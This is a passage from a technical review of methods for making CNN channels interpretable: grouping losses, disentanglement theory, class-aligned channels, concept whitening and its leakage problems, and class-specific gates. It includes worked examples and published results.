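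After training, Li and colleagues used the sub-class labels of the test images to name the neurons. For each image, they found the most active of the five neurons for its true super-class, and each neuron took the name of the sub-class that activated it most often in this way. They then measured how accurately the named neurons classified sub-classes, and repeated the experiment on a small version of ImageNet with 66 sub-classes in ten super-classes:

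| Training | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Super-class labels, with competition | 43.96% | 35.40% |
| Super-class labels, no competition | 22.47% | 9.83% |
| Sub-class labels, AlexNet-style network | 50.31% | 47.16% |
| Chance, as Li and colleagues calculated it | 20.00% | 17.33% |

The comparison with the network without competition is strong evidence that competition made the neurons specialise in sub-classes. The chance figures are less reliable. If the researchers had scored neurons the same way they named them, choosing only among those for the correct super-class, majority naming alone would have guaranteed at least 15 per cent on Small ImageNet. The network without competition got less than 10 per cent, so the scoring must have been stricter, perhaps because the network also had to identify the correct super-class. The number of sub-classes was set in advance, since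 the researchers gave each super-class exactly as many neurons as it had sub-classes.

The same competition can act on convolutional filters. In another network, Li and colleagues divided the first layer's filters into pairs, and filters for vertical edges tended to be paired with filters for horizontal edges.

Romanov and Rumshisky (2017), in *Forced to Learn*, gave their network even less information. They split CIFAR-10 into two arbitrary halves, with aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one and the other five classes in the other, and trained a CNN to tell the halves apart. An ordinary network used mostly two of the 15 neurons in its second-to-last layer, one for each half. Their added loss penalises any two images that share a label but activate the layer in similar ways:

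penalty(i, j) = max(0, m − KL(h(i), h(j))) + max(0, m − KL(h(j), h(i)))

Here h(i) is the pattern of activations for image i, rescaled to add up to 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical patterns and grows as they become more different. A pair adds no penalty once the divergence in each direction reaches the margin m.

To see whether the neurons had separated the hidden classes, Romanov and Rumshisky clustered the activations and compared the clusters with the ten original classes. Adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.194 for the ordinary network to 0.376 with the added loss. An existing penalty called XCov reached 0.321, so much of the gain did not depend on the new loss. The separation was far from complete. The loss pushes two dogs apart as readily as a dog and a ship, since each pair has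 the same training label, so it relies on different-looking images being easier for the network to separate.

### Why grouping needs built-in assumptions

Each of these methods has to add an assumption because no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from images alone, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor of an image, such as an object's size or colour, changes only one number in it.

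Suppose two independent factors, size a and colour b, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The mixed variables u and v are also independent and follow the same distribution as a and b. Generating images from u and v, by first undoing the mixing, produces exactly the same collection of images as generating them from a and b. But a representation with one number for a and one for b is entangled with respect to u and v, and it is impossible to tell from the images which pair is the real one.

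The theorem generalises this example. For any two or more independent factors with a joint probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that mix every factor into every output and leave the joint distribution unchanged. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), methods can still separate the factors in practice with explicit supervision, implicit supervision, or built-in assumptions that match the data.

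The theorem does not apply directly to image classifiers, which learn from class labels. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, training a classifier recovers the underlying factors, but only up to a linear transformation. Such a transformation can still mix every factor into every channel. This agrees with Bau and colleagues' rotation test, in which a layer's channels could lose most of their meanings without the network's accuracy changing.

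To choose among these mixtures, the part-filter method assumes that a part is compact and appears once. Shen and colleagues assume that filters for the same part or region respond in the same places, and that a layer divides into K such groups. Li and colleagues assume that the sub-classes of a super-class are mutually exclusive and that their number is known. Romanov and Rumshisky assume that images with the same label contain differences worth separating. If the assumption is wrong for a dataset, training still produces groups, but they may not match anything useful.

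*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) challenges the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It proves that a learner can recover the factors without labels, even if they are statistically dependent, under two conditions. Each factor must change the image in a direction at right angles to the changes caused by the others, and every combination of factor values must be possible. If the factors are independent, at most one may be normally distributed, which rules out the example with size and colour. The proof is compatible with the theorem because it makes a different assumption. Whether parts of animals in photographs satisfy that assumption is an open question, since turning a bird's body, for instance, also moves its head and wings.

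Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random starting point. Settings that worked on one dataset and measure matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9 per cent of the time on another dataset and measure. Picking out the good runs seemed to require labels. These models reconstruct images instead of classifying them, but the results suggest that a single run of any grouping method may be unreliable.

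### Grouping in newer networks

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) applies Shen and colleagues' grouping to concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from them. The grouping loss itself uses no concept labels. It compares filters by their average activation on each image. Averaging discards position, so filters for heads and tails could look similar if photographs usually show both.

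Huang and colleagues divided the filters of one ResNet-18 layer into 16 groups. Their coherence score is high if the filters in a group correlate most strongly with the same concept. Coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that belong to its main group.

| Dataset | Coherence, standard | Coherence, with grouping loss | Coverage, standard | Coverage, with grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
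| Birds (CUB) | 0.610 | 0.858 | 0.409 | 0.443 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.148 | 0.206 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.243 | 0.264 |

On the bird dataset, coherence rose considerably and class accuracy went from 65.3 to 68.7 per cent. But on all three datasets, more than half of a concept's relevant filters were still outside its main group. With 64 groups instead of 16, coverage on the bird dataset fell to 0.149. The grouping loss made groups purer but did little to stop concepts from spreading across groups. Each figure comes from a single training run.

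Other researchers have arranged channels on a grid so that neighbours become similar, which avoids having to choose the number of groups. *TopoNets* (2025) arranges a layer's weights in a sheet and trains the sheet to resemble a blurred copy of itself. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports that training neighbours to have similar weights produced smooth clusters of activity, while training them to have similar activations produced an alternating pattern of correlated and uncorrelated units.

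Neighbouring units can work together without becoming easier to interpret individually. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), a measure of how strongly a class's 16 most active units affect the network rose from 1.68 to 2.79 with topographic training. Those units were also 6.1 per cent closer together on the grid, but individual neurons did not become more monosemantic.

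### Names and recognisable meanings

Training with any of these losses produces groups without names. Shen and colleagues sorted filters into part filters and region filters by hand, and Li and colleagues needed the sub-class labels they had withheld during training. Huang and colleagues used concept labels to identify the concept each group represented. Grouping saves some of this work because one name can cover many filters, but the name still has to come from a person or a labelled dataset.

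People may also not recognise what a group responds to. The losses reward regularities in activations, many of which have no everyday name. If most birds in a dataset perch on branches, a group that responds to feet and branch together could satisfy the loss just as well as a group that responds to feet alone. Shen and colleagues show a few filters with no meaningful pattern and describe such failures as rare, but they did not ask people to identify what the groups respond to.

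Huang and colleagues caution that a high score for matching a group to a concept label may reflect a shortcut or concepts that tend to occur together. When they masked the background of the bird photographs, class accuracy fell from 68.7 to 40.2 per cent with the grouping loss, and from 65.3 to 36.0 per cent without it. Masked photographs look unlike the training images, which may explain part of both drops, but with the grouping loss, predictions still clearly depended on the background.

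## Fixing in advance what each channel stands for

With grouping methods, someone has to work out after training what each group of filters represents. A designer can avoid this by choosing before training which class or concept each channel will stand for and building that choice into the network or its loss.

### One map per class

The simplest version gives the last convolutional layer exactly one feature map per class. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, introduced it to replace the fully connected layers that most CNNs then used as classifiers, which had many weights and tended to overfit. Their network averages each class's map and passes the averages straight to the softmax:

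score(c) = average of x(c; i, j) over all positions i, j

Each class has a weight of 1 for its own map and 0 for every other, and training cannot change these weights. Lin and colleagues also replaced ordinary filters with small neural networks that slide over the image, because they doubted that a single weighted sum could capture something as varied as a class.

On CIFAR-10, this network had an error rate of 10.41 per cent. Replacing the averaging with a fully connected layer raised the error rate to 11.59 per cent, or 10.88 with dropout, which randomly switches off half of the activations during training. Fixing the link between maps and classes therefore did not reduce accuracy here. In a more conventional CNN, averaging gave an error rate of 16.46 per cent, slightly worse than the 15.99 per cent of a fully connected layer with dropout. Lin and colleagues suggest that producing one map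 per class may be too hard for ordinary filters.

They describe the maps as confidence maps for the classes. In their example images, the strongest activations in the correct class's map lie roughly on the object, although the training labels contained no locations. But they include only a few selected images and the top 10 per cent of activations, so the examples don't show how often a map responds to the background or to another class.

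### Why a class map only repeats the class score

The invented network for cars, trucks and dogs shows how little a class map adds. Multiplying each feature map for the car photograph by the car class's weight for that filter, then adding the results cell by cell, produces a map for the car class:

| Cell | Wheel filter × 1 | Windscreen filter × 2 | Car map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 8 | 8 |
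| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The average of the car map is 16/4 = 4, which is the car score. The top left cell contributes 2 points and each bottom cell contributes 1, so the map is the class score spread over the image. It shows where the evidence for a car is but not what it is, so someone who saw only this map would not know that the evidence in the top left was a windscreen.

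The same calculation works for any network that ends with global average pooling and a linear classifier. Adding a layer that computes these maps would give one channel per class without changing any predictions, but the filters in the layer below would still be shared between classes.

Lin and colleagues also apply a rectifier to their maps, which removes evidence against a class. In the truck map, a rectifier would change the windscreen's contribution from −4 to 0 and raise the truck score from 1 to 2.

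The class selectivity index and the mutual information score would both reach their maximum if each channel were active for every image of its own class and inactive for all others, however entangled the earlier layers were. A channel can therefore score highly by repeating the network's output, and high scores in the last layer may show only that the network classifies accurately. Class-aligned channels can explain more if each class has several that respond to different patterns, or if the alignment begins early enough in the network to show how the class score builds up.

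### Several filters for each class

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Discriminative Features via Label Consistent Neural Network*, assigned a fixed set of neurons in a late layer to each class. Their aim was accuracy, not interpretability. Suppose a layer has seven neurons, with two for class 1, three for class 2 and two for class 3. For an image of class 2, the target pattern q is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The loss penalises departures from it:

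loss = classification loss + α × ‖q − A·x‖²

Here x is the layer's activations, A is a matrix learned during training, and α was 0.05 or less in most of the experiments. On Caltech101, a dataset of 101 object categories, the added term raised VGG-16's accuracy from 92.5 to 93.7 per cent. On ImageNet, it raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 62.6 to 68.7 per cent, but the baseline was weak. The baseline's top five guesses included the correct class for 85.5 per cent of images, compared with a published figure of 89.9 per cent for GoogLeNet. The added term raised the baseline's top-five accuracy to 89.0 per cent.

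The matrix A weakens the assignment because it can separate classes that the neurons mix. Suppose a layer has one neuron for dogs and one for cats, and its activations are (2, 1) for every dog and (1, 2) for every cat. The matrix with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3) turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The penalty is then zero even though both neurons respond to both classes.

Measurements by Jiang and colleagues suggest that much of the mixing survived in the layer itself. For two classes of video, they calculated the entropy of the average activation pattern over the layer's 4,096 neurons. The added term lowered it from between 10.6 and 11.0 to between 9.4 and 10.8. If these figures are in bits, as their size suggests, an even spread would have an entropy of 12, while activity confined to a class's own 40 or so neurons would have an entropy of at most about 5.3. The transformed outputs,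 A·x, were much more sharply peaked. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that classes use one another's neurons.

Wang, Morariu and Davis (2016), in *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition*, removed the learned matrix. They gave each class ten filters and calculated a class score with no adjustable weights:

score(c) = average over the class's ten filters of [the filter's highest activation anywhere in the image]

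Training can lower the loss on this score only by changing the filters or the layers below them. The filters detect small patches, since each position corresponds to a patch of 92 by 92 pixels in an image of 448 by 448. When Wang and colleagues replaced the highest activation with the average, accuracy on the bird photographs of CUB200-2011 fell from 85.8 to 80.4 per cent, because averaging encouraged moderate responses everywhere.

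They added these filters to an ordinary network and combined the predictions of both. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84.1 to 87.4 per cent on birds, from 91.7 to 93.1 on car models and from 88.5 to 91.7 on aircraft. With VGG-16 on birds, the extra filters alone gave 82.2 per cent. Initialising each filter from typical patches of its own class raised this to 84.4, and adding the loss on the fixed class scores raised it to 85.8.

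This is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that rewarding class selectivity lowered accuracy, because Wang and colleagues left most of the network free to share filters and gave the loss on the fixed scores a weight of only 0.1.

With ten filters per class, it is also possible to see which parts of an object the filters respond to, as well as the class score. One filter for the Tesla Model S responded to the car's distinctive tail, and the ten filters shown for another car model covered different regions. However, one filter responded to licence plates, which appear on many cars. The average responses for some car classes also had extra peaks at other classes' filters, which Wang and colleagues attribute to common patterns and to similar models such as the Audi A4 and A6. They plotted average responses for only three car classes and one bird species, so it is unknown how often filters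 respond to other classes overall.

### Keeping channels in order through the network

In an ordinary CNN, a pattern in channel 5 of one layer may move to channel 80 of the next, so fixing the meaning of the last channels reveals little about the earlier ones. The Feature-Align CNN, which Farvardin and Chapman (2026) describe in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, limits how much each channel can change from one layer to the next. If x(L) is the output of layer L, then

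x(L) = ReLU[(1 − 1/L)·x(L−1) + (1/L)·tanh(F(x(L−1)))]

F is a block of convolutions that can mix channels, and tanh limits its output to between −1 and 1. In layer 10, each channel's new value is 90 per cent of its previous value, plus or minus at most 0.1 from the mixed part.

Multiplying the equation by L shows that L·x(L) and (L−1)·x(L−1) differ by at most 1. So if the network has N layers and each layer's output is rescaled by L/N, the rescaled value of a channel changes by at most 1/N per layer. In the 24-layer network that Farvardin and Chapman tested, that limit is about 0.04. They extend the proof to networks that shrink their feature maps between layers.

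A channel can lose its meaning even if it changes gradually. Its rescaled value is at most 0.5 halfway through the network, and the remaining 12 layers can together change it by 0.5, which is enough to erase it.

At the end of the network, each class has a fixed group of R maps, and its score is the average of all the cells in that group. Farvardin and Chapman used 20 maps per class for CIFAR-10 and six for datasets with 100 classes. They argue that fixing the groups avoids a problem with Liang and colleagues' gates, which make it harder for training to converge because the assignment has to be learned.

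They also prove that averaging a class's maps gives the same picture as Grad-CAM, a widely used method for showing which parts of an image raised a class's score. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score would rise if the map's activations rose, adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. In the Feature-Align CNN, raising any cell in the class's own maps raises its score by the same amount, and raising a cell in any other map has no effect. The class's own maps therefore get equal weights and the others get none, which leaves the average of the class's maps. (The published proof omits the number of cells from one step, but this changes only the overall scale.)

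This is useful because one pass through the network produces the maps for every class. But the equality depends only on the fixed averaging at the end, so it also holds for Lin and colleagues' design and does not show that the earlier channels are aligned. Grad-CAM maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, and the equality confirms that the network's own maps have the same limitation.

Farvardin and Chapman trained their networks with a deliberately simple procedure and compared them with ResNets trained in the same way or with a standard procedure. These are the accuracies in per cent, where ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes:

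| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-Align CNN, fixed averaging | 93.13 | 77.03 | 81.78 |
| Feature-Align CNN, learned linear classifier | 93.80 | 75.32 | 77.50 |
| Same layers, ordinary skip connections and classifier | 92.97 | 75.07 | 76.98 |
| ResNet-18, simple training | 93.57 | 73.96 | 77.74 |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.89 | 77.31 | 83.44 |

Fixed averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points on the two datasets with 100 classes and lowered it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. With standard training, ResNet-18 was still better on all three datasets, though by less than two points. The table doesn't show whether the Feature-Align CNN would also have improved with standard training.

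The researchers tested the maps by removing growing shares of each image's pixels according to their importance in the maps, then measuring accuracy on what remained. Two slower methods, which repeatedly cover parts of an image to see how the prediction changes, did better than the Feature-Align maps when up to 20 per cent of the pixels were removed, and about as well at 40 to 60 per cent. The paper describes the test as removing the most important pixels first, but its discussion of the results makes sense only if the least important were removed first.

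The Feature-Align maps contain no negative values, so unlike the slower methods, they cannot identify regions that count against a class. The maps from earlier layers are also less reliable. For a photograph of a stork, the early maps for the stork class were active on the grass, and this faded only after layer 9. Farvardin and Chapman interpret this as showing how much depth the network needs to recognise a stork. They did not measure how class-specific the individual filters were, or whether the six maps for a class responded to different things.

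### Concept whitening

Channels can also stand for named concepts, such as "bed" or "aeroplane", that are not among the classes the network predicts. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced a layer for this purpose, which replaces a batch normalisation layer. It first removes the correlations between channels, then rotates the axes so that labelled examples of each concept strongly activate one axis. This rotation gives channels meanings, unlike the random rotations Bau and colleagues used, which destroyed them.

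If z is the list of channel activations at one position, μ its average and Σ the matrix of covariances between channels, the whitening step is

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Afterwards, every channel has a variance of 1 and no two channels are correlated. This remains true after any rotation, so the layer can choose the rotation that suits the concepts best. It looks for a matrix Q, with one column q(j) for each axis, that solves this problem:

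maximise the sum over concepts j of [average of q(j)ᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j]

subject to QᵀQ = I

The constraint keeps the axes at right angles and equal in length. Without it, the layer could increase the sum just by stretching an axis, or point two axes in the same direction.

Suppose two channels, a and b, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The average aeroplane gives (2, 1) and the average bed gives (1, 2), so each channel responds half as strongly to the wrong concept as to the right one. One way to whiten the channels is to replace them with (a + b)/√3.2 and (b − a)/√0.8. The average aeroplane then becomes (1.68, −1.12) and the average bed (1.68, 1.12). The best rotation, by 45 degrees, gives (1.98, 0.40) for the aeroplane and (0.40, 1.98) for the bed. Each axis now responds a fifth as strongly to the wrong concept as to the right one.

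The network learns to classify images while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, training pauses to update Q using the concept examples while everything else stays fixed. Chen and colleagues reduce each feature map to a single activation by taking the highest value in each small region and averaging these values. If the network was already trained, one further pass through the training images was usually enough.

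### Purity and accuracy

Chen and colleagues trained networks on the scenes of Places365 and took their concepts from the 80 object categories of MS COCO, a dataset with labelled boxes around objects. Their main accuracy test used three randomly chosen concepts at a time and averaged the results over different layers:

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
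| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the same research group, cites concept whitening among methods that improve interpretability without losing accuracy. The evidence supports this for a small number of concepts. But naming nine channels in a layer of 512 leaves 503 unnamed, so the test doesn't show how naming all of them would affect accuracy.

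To measure purity, Chen and colleagues used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the concept activates its axis more than a randomly chosen image of something else. Guessing would give 0.5. In ResNet-18, the results depended heavily on the layer:

| Concept | 2nd layer | 16th layer |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

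For most of the 14 concepts tested, the axes were purer than the best single filter in an ordinary network, and purer than directions found by training a linear classifier on the network afterwards. The images were crops of single objects, so the axes might be less pure on whole scenes.

Images of different concepts also became easier to tell apart. Chen and colleagues divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with concept whitening. Without whitening, adding a loss that trained each axis to classify its concept lowered the ratio only to 0.85, so training the axes this way was not enough to separate the concepts.

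Someone who relies only on an axis's label can still misunderstand the channel. In the second layer, the images that most activated the aeroplane axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, whether or not they contained an aeroplane. Chen and colleagues consider such results useful for discovering what an early layer uses to approximate a concept.

The researchers tested whether the network uses a concept by shuffling the values on its axis between images and measuring how much the loss rose. Shuffling the aeroplane axis made the network worse at recognising airfields but not bedrooms. They also applied the test to a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, with one axis for patients under 20 and another for lesions of at least 10 millimetres. The age axis had almost no effect, while the size axis mattered more than most. The most important axis was an unnamed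 one that seemed to respond to the lesion's border, a feature doctors use to detect melanoma. The dataset had no labels for irregular borders, so the researchers could not have assigned an axis to them in advance.

### Concept labels and correlated concepts

Someone must therefore choose the concepts and collect examples of them before training. Chen and colleagues let the examples come from a separate dataset, as they did with MS COCO and Places365, so the main dataset doesn't need concept labels. Someone must still know which concepts matter. Researchers continue to use the method when they know this. For example, *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies crystals.

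Whitening also conflicts with concepts that naturally occur together. Suppose 40 per cent of images show sky and 10 per cent show an aeroplane, always with sky. Two perfect detectors that output 1 when their concept is present and 0 otherwise would have a correlation of 0.41. Concept whitening forces the correlation to zero, so at least one axis cannot match its concept exactly.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes, which could be correlated with each other but not with axes in other groups. This would fit aeroplanes and sky better, but it would also allow some mixing within each group. They left the idea to future work. Rudin and colleagues still list the complete separation of labelled concepts among ten open challenges.

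### Information on the wrong axis

A more serious criticism is that an axis can also carry information about other concepts, a problem known as concept leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept whitening network to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They assigned one axis to the digit 1 and another to the digit 2, and left the rest free to represent other information, such as the digit 3. The axes passed all of Chen and colleagues' purity tests, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict whether an image showed a 1, a 2 or a 3 from any single axis, including the unassigned ones. Some overlap is unavoidable, since an image of a 1 cannot also be a 2, but a pure axis for the digit 1 would not help to distinguish a 2 from a 3.

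Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, purity tests reduce each feature map to a single number, but the next layer receives the whole map. An axis for the digit 1 could have the same low summary value for every 2 and 3 but be active at the top of the map for a 2 and at the bottom for a 3. Second, the axes can be uncorrelated without being independent. If one channel is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and another is its square, they are uncorrelated, but the first determines the second.

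Leakage also made explanations wrong, because the importance the trained network gave the three concepts did not match their true importance for the task. Leakage can be hard to notice because it doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stored the name of a basketball team in a concept labelled "young" because the name helped predict the person's sex.

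Concept bottleneck models have the same problem. Mahinpei and colleagues trained one to recognise the digits 4 and 5, using only images of other digits, and then used its two outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were always "no", so they could not help with this, and guessing would have been right half the time. The model's outputs gave 69 per cent accuracy because its confidence that an image was a 4 or a 5 also reflected other features of the image.

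Chen and colleagues say that their method gives some insight into a network but does not fully explain its calculations, so part of this criticism does not apply to them. An axis can help find images of beds even if it also carries other information. But the leakage undermines their stronger suggestion that whitening concentrates a concept's signal on its own axis, and it makes the axes less reliable for explaining individual predictions.

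Better tests could at least reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares how well a simple classifier predicts the class from a model's concept values and from the true concept labels. If the classifier does better with the model's values, they must contain information that the true labels don't. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring a concept's representation to be separate from the other factors that generate the image, even when those factors change.

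Preventing leakage is harder. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest training to minimize the mutual information between the axes, provided that the concepts are independent. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this assumption of independence as a limitation. Even when the concepts are independent, one axis could still encode several of them, as long as no other axis encodes the same ones. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend that experts help define the concepts and supervise the training.

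## Learning which filters belong to which class

A designer who assigns filters to classes before training has to guess how many filters each class needs and which classes could share them. Two methods learn the assignment during training instead. In the paper that introduced the term filter-class entanglement, Liang and colleagues proposed the Class-Specific Gate, which learns a table of gates that pass a filter's activation on for some classes and hold it back for others. PICNN, by Guo and colleagues, learns the probability that each filter belongs to each class. Both methods usually act on the last convolutional layer and need only the class label of each image.

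### Two paths through one network

Liang and colleagues took the idea from cell biology, where stem cells develop into neurons and other specialised cells. They expected filters in the last convolutional layer to specialise similarly. Deep filters already respond to features of certain classes, and they overlap enough that some can specialise without the layer losing information.

During training, an image can take either of two paths. The standard path is the ordinary network. On the gated path, the network multiplies each filter's feature map by a number between 0 and 1, then passes the result to the same classifier. If y is the image's true class and G(y, k) is the gate for that class and filter k, the gated path gives class c the score

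score(c) = b(c) + w(c, 1)·G(y, 1)·a(1) + … + w(c, K)·G(y, K)·a(K)

The row of gates depends only on the true class, so it is the same whichever class the network is scoring. Here is a possible gate matrix for the invented network for cars, trucks and dogs:

| Class | Filter 1 (wheel) | Filter 2 (windscreen) | Filter 3 (cargo bed) | Filter 4 (dog's ear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
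| Truck | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a photograph of a truck gives average activations of 2, 0.5, 1 and 0. On the standard path, the truck scores 3.5 and the car 2. On the gated path, the truck row reduces the wheel activation to 1.2 and blocks the windscreen filter, so the truck scores 3.2 and the car 0.2. The truck's lead doubles from 1.5 points to 3 because the gates remove some of the evidence for a car.

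Training minimises a joint loss over the network's weights and the gates:

loss = L(standard) + λ1 × L(gated) + λ2 × excess(G)

The first two terms are the classification losses of the two paths. The third is a penalty that applies when the sum of all the gates exceeds a limit, g. The constants λ1 and λ2 weight the gated path's loss and the penalty.

The penalty forces the gates to be selective, and the gated loss determines which ones stay open. If trucks are hard to recognise without the wheel filter, closing its truck gate raises the gated loss, so training tends to keep that gate open. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues explain in *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* how the gates then change the filters. A filter whose truck gate is closed can affect a truck's scores only on the standard path. To keep the two paths' outputs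 similar, training minimises that filter's response to trucks.

### Why the density cannot fall below 1/C

The limit on the sum of the gates would have little effect on its own, because the network could make every gate small and every activation large to compensate. Liang and colleagues therefore require each filter to have at least one gate equal to 1. After each update, they divide a filter's gates by the largest one and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1. For example, gates of 1.1, 0.55 and −0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.

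This rule also sets a minimum for the density of the matrix, which is the sum of the gates divided by the number of gates:

density = (sum of all G(c, k)) / (C × K)

Each column contains a 1 and no negative numbers, so it sums to at least 1. The K columns therefore sum to at least K, and the density is at least K/(C × K) = 1/C. The density equals 1/C only if each filter has one open gate and the rest closed.

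The gates in the example add up to 4.6, so the density is 4.6/12 = 0.383. Only the truck gate for wheels keeps it above the minimum of 1/3. With a strong enough penalty, the density should also be at most g/(C × K). Setting g equal to the number of filters assigns each filter to a single class, and a higher g lets classes share filters.

Liang and colleagues present sharing filters between classes as an advantage over fixed assignments, but their main CIFAR-10 network had almost no sharing in its gates. The network had 64 filters and ten classes, and they capped the density of its gate matrix at 0.1, which was also the minimum. The trained matrix had a density of 0.1000, so each filter effectively had one class. They set a looser cap for a network that distinguished six kinds of animal from the Pascal VOC dataset. Its gate matrix had a density of 0.1996, compared with a minimum of 0.167,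 so a filter's gates added up to about 1.2 on average.

### Alternating between the paths

Training both paths on every batch of images worked poorly. The gates block most channels, so the gated path sends much weaker corrections back to the filters than the standard path does, and the filters specialise slowly. Liang and colleagues therefore used only one path in each epoch (one pass through the training images). In a gated epoch, they updated the weights and the gates to reduce the gated loss and the penalty. In a standard epoch, they updated only the weights.

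Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs, and one in every three was gated. For the animals, training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and ran for ten standard epochs, after which two in every three epochs were gated. Accuracy rose and fell with the schedule at first, but it settled slightly higher than when both paths were trained together.

The gates shape the filters during training, but they need the true class, which is unknown for a new image, so the trained network uses only the standard path.

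### Accuracy and class specificity

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 reached an accuracy of 0.9192 with gated training and 0.9169 with ordinary training. This difference of 23 out of 10,000 test images could easily be chance. On the animals, a ResNet-152 reached 0.8518 with gated training and 0.8447 with ordinary training, a difference of about 12 out of 1,700 test images. The second comparison may not be fair, because one version of the appendix says that Liang and colleagues froze different numbers of layers in the two networks. The results suggest that gated training did not noticeably harm accuracy, but they don't show that it helped.

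This is a better outcome than Leavitt and Morcos got by rewarding class selectivity. They also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and even their weakest reward lowered its accuracy. The gates act on one layer instead of several, and the network trained without them in two of every three epochs. The gates also allocate filters to classes, whereas Leavitt and Morcos rewarded each filter separately. No experiment has tested which of these differences explains the better outcome.

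The average filter's mutual information score rose from 0.1119 to 0.1603, or from about a third to about half of 0.325, the maximum for ten equally common classes. The filters are still much less specific than their gates, because a filter whose gate is closed for nine classes may still respond to some of them on the standard path, where no gate blocks it.

The gates showed which class each filter was most closely tied to. When Liang and colleagues compared the gate matrix with the table of mutual information between filters and classes, the largest entries were in nearly the same positions.

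### Removing the filters for planes

Liang and colleagues also removed filters from the two CIFAR-10 networks to see which classes were affected. The gated network could no longer recognise planes after they removed every filter whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5. The ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10 per cent of its filters that were most active on planes. Removing the filters for two classes at once gave similar results. The researchers report the results as tables of which classes the network confused, without giving accuracies.

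The test removed a similar number of filters from each network, since 10 per cent of 64 is about six and the gated network had 6.4 filters per class on average, but it used different rules to choose them. A filter that is highly active on planes may be just as active on every other class, or have small classifier weights, in which case removing it would do little to accuracy on planes in particular. When Bau and colleagues chose filters by the damage their removal caused, removing 20 out of 512 from an ordinary network reduced its accuracy on ski resorts to near chance. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network might also have failed on planes if Liang and colleagues had chosen its filters that way.

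The gated network's result still shows that the gates correctly identified filters the network needed for planes, and that the remaining filters could not replace them. Someone inspecting or repairing the network can read this information directly from the gate matrix, whereas Bau and colleagues had to remove each filter in turn to find it.

Liang and colleagues also used the gates to study misclassifications. They compared the average activations of a class's images with each row of the gate matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The activations of correctly classified images usually matched the row of the true class best. Those of misclassified images often matched the rows of similar classes, such as car for truck or plane for ship.

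This helps explain individual errors, since a truck misclassified as a car has activated filters that belong to cars. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the pattern is some evidence that specialised filters improve accuracy. But the classifier uses these same activations, so a truck that it mistakes for a car is likely to have car-like activations whether or not specialisation improves accuracy.

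### Fixed gates and correlated filters

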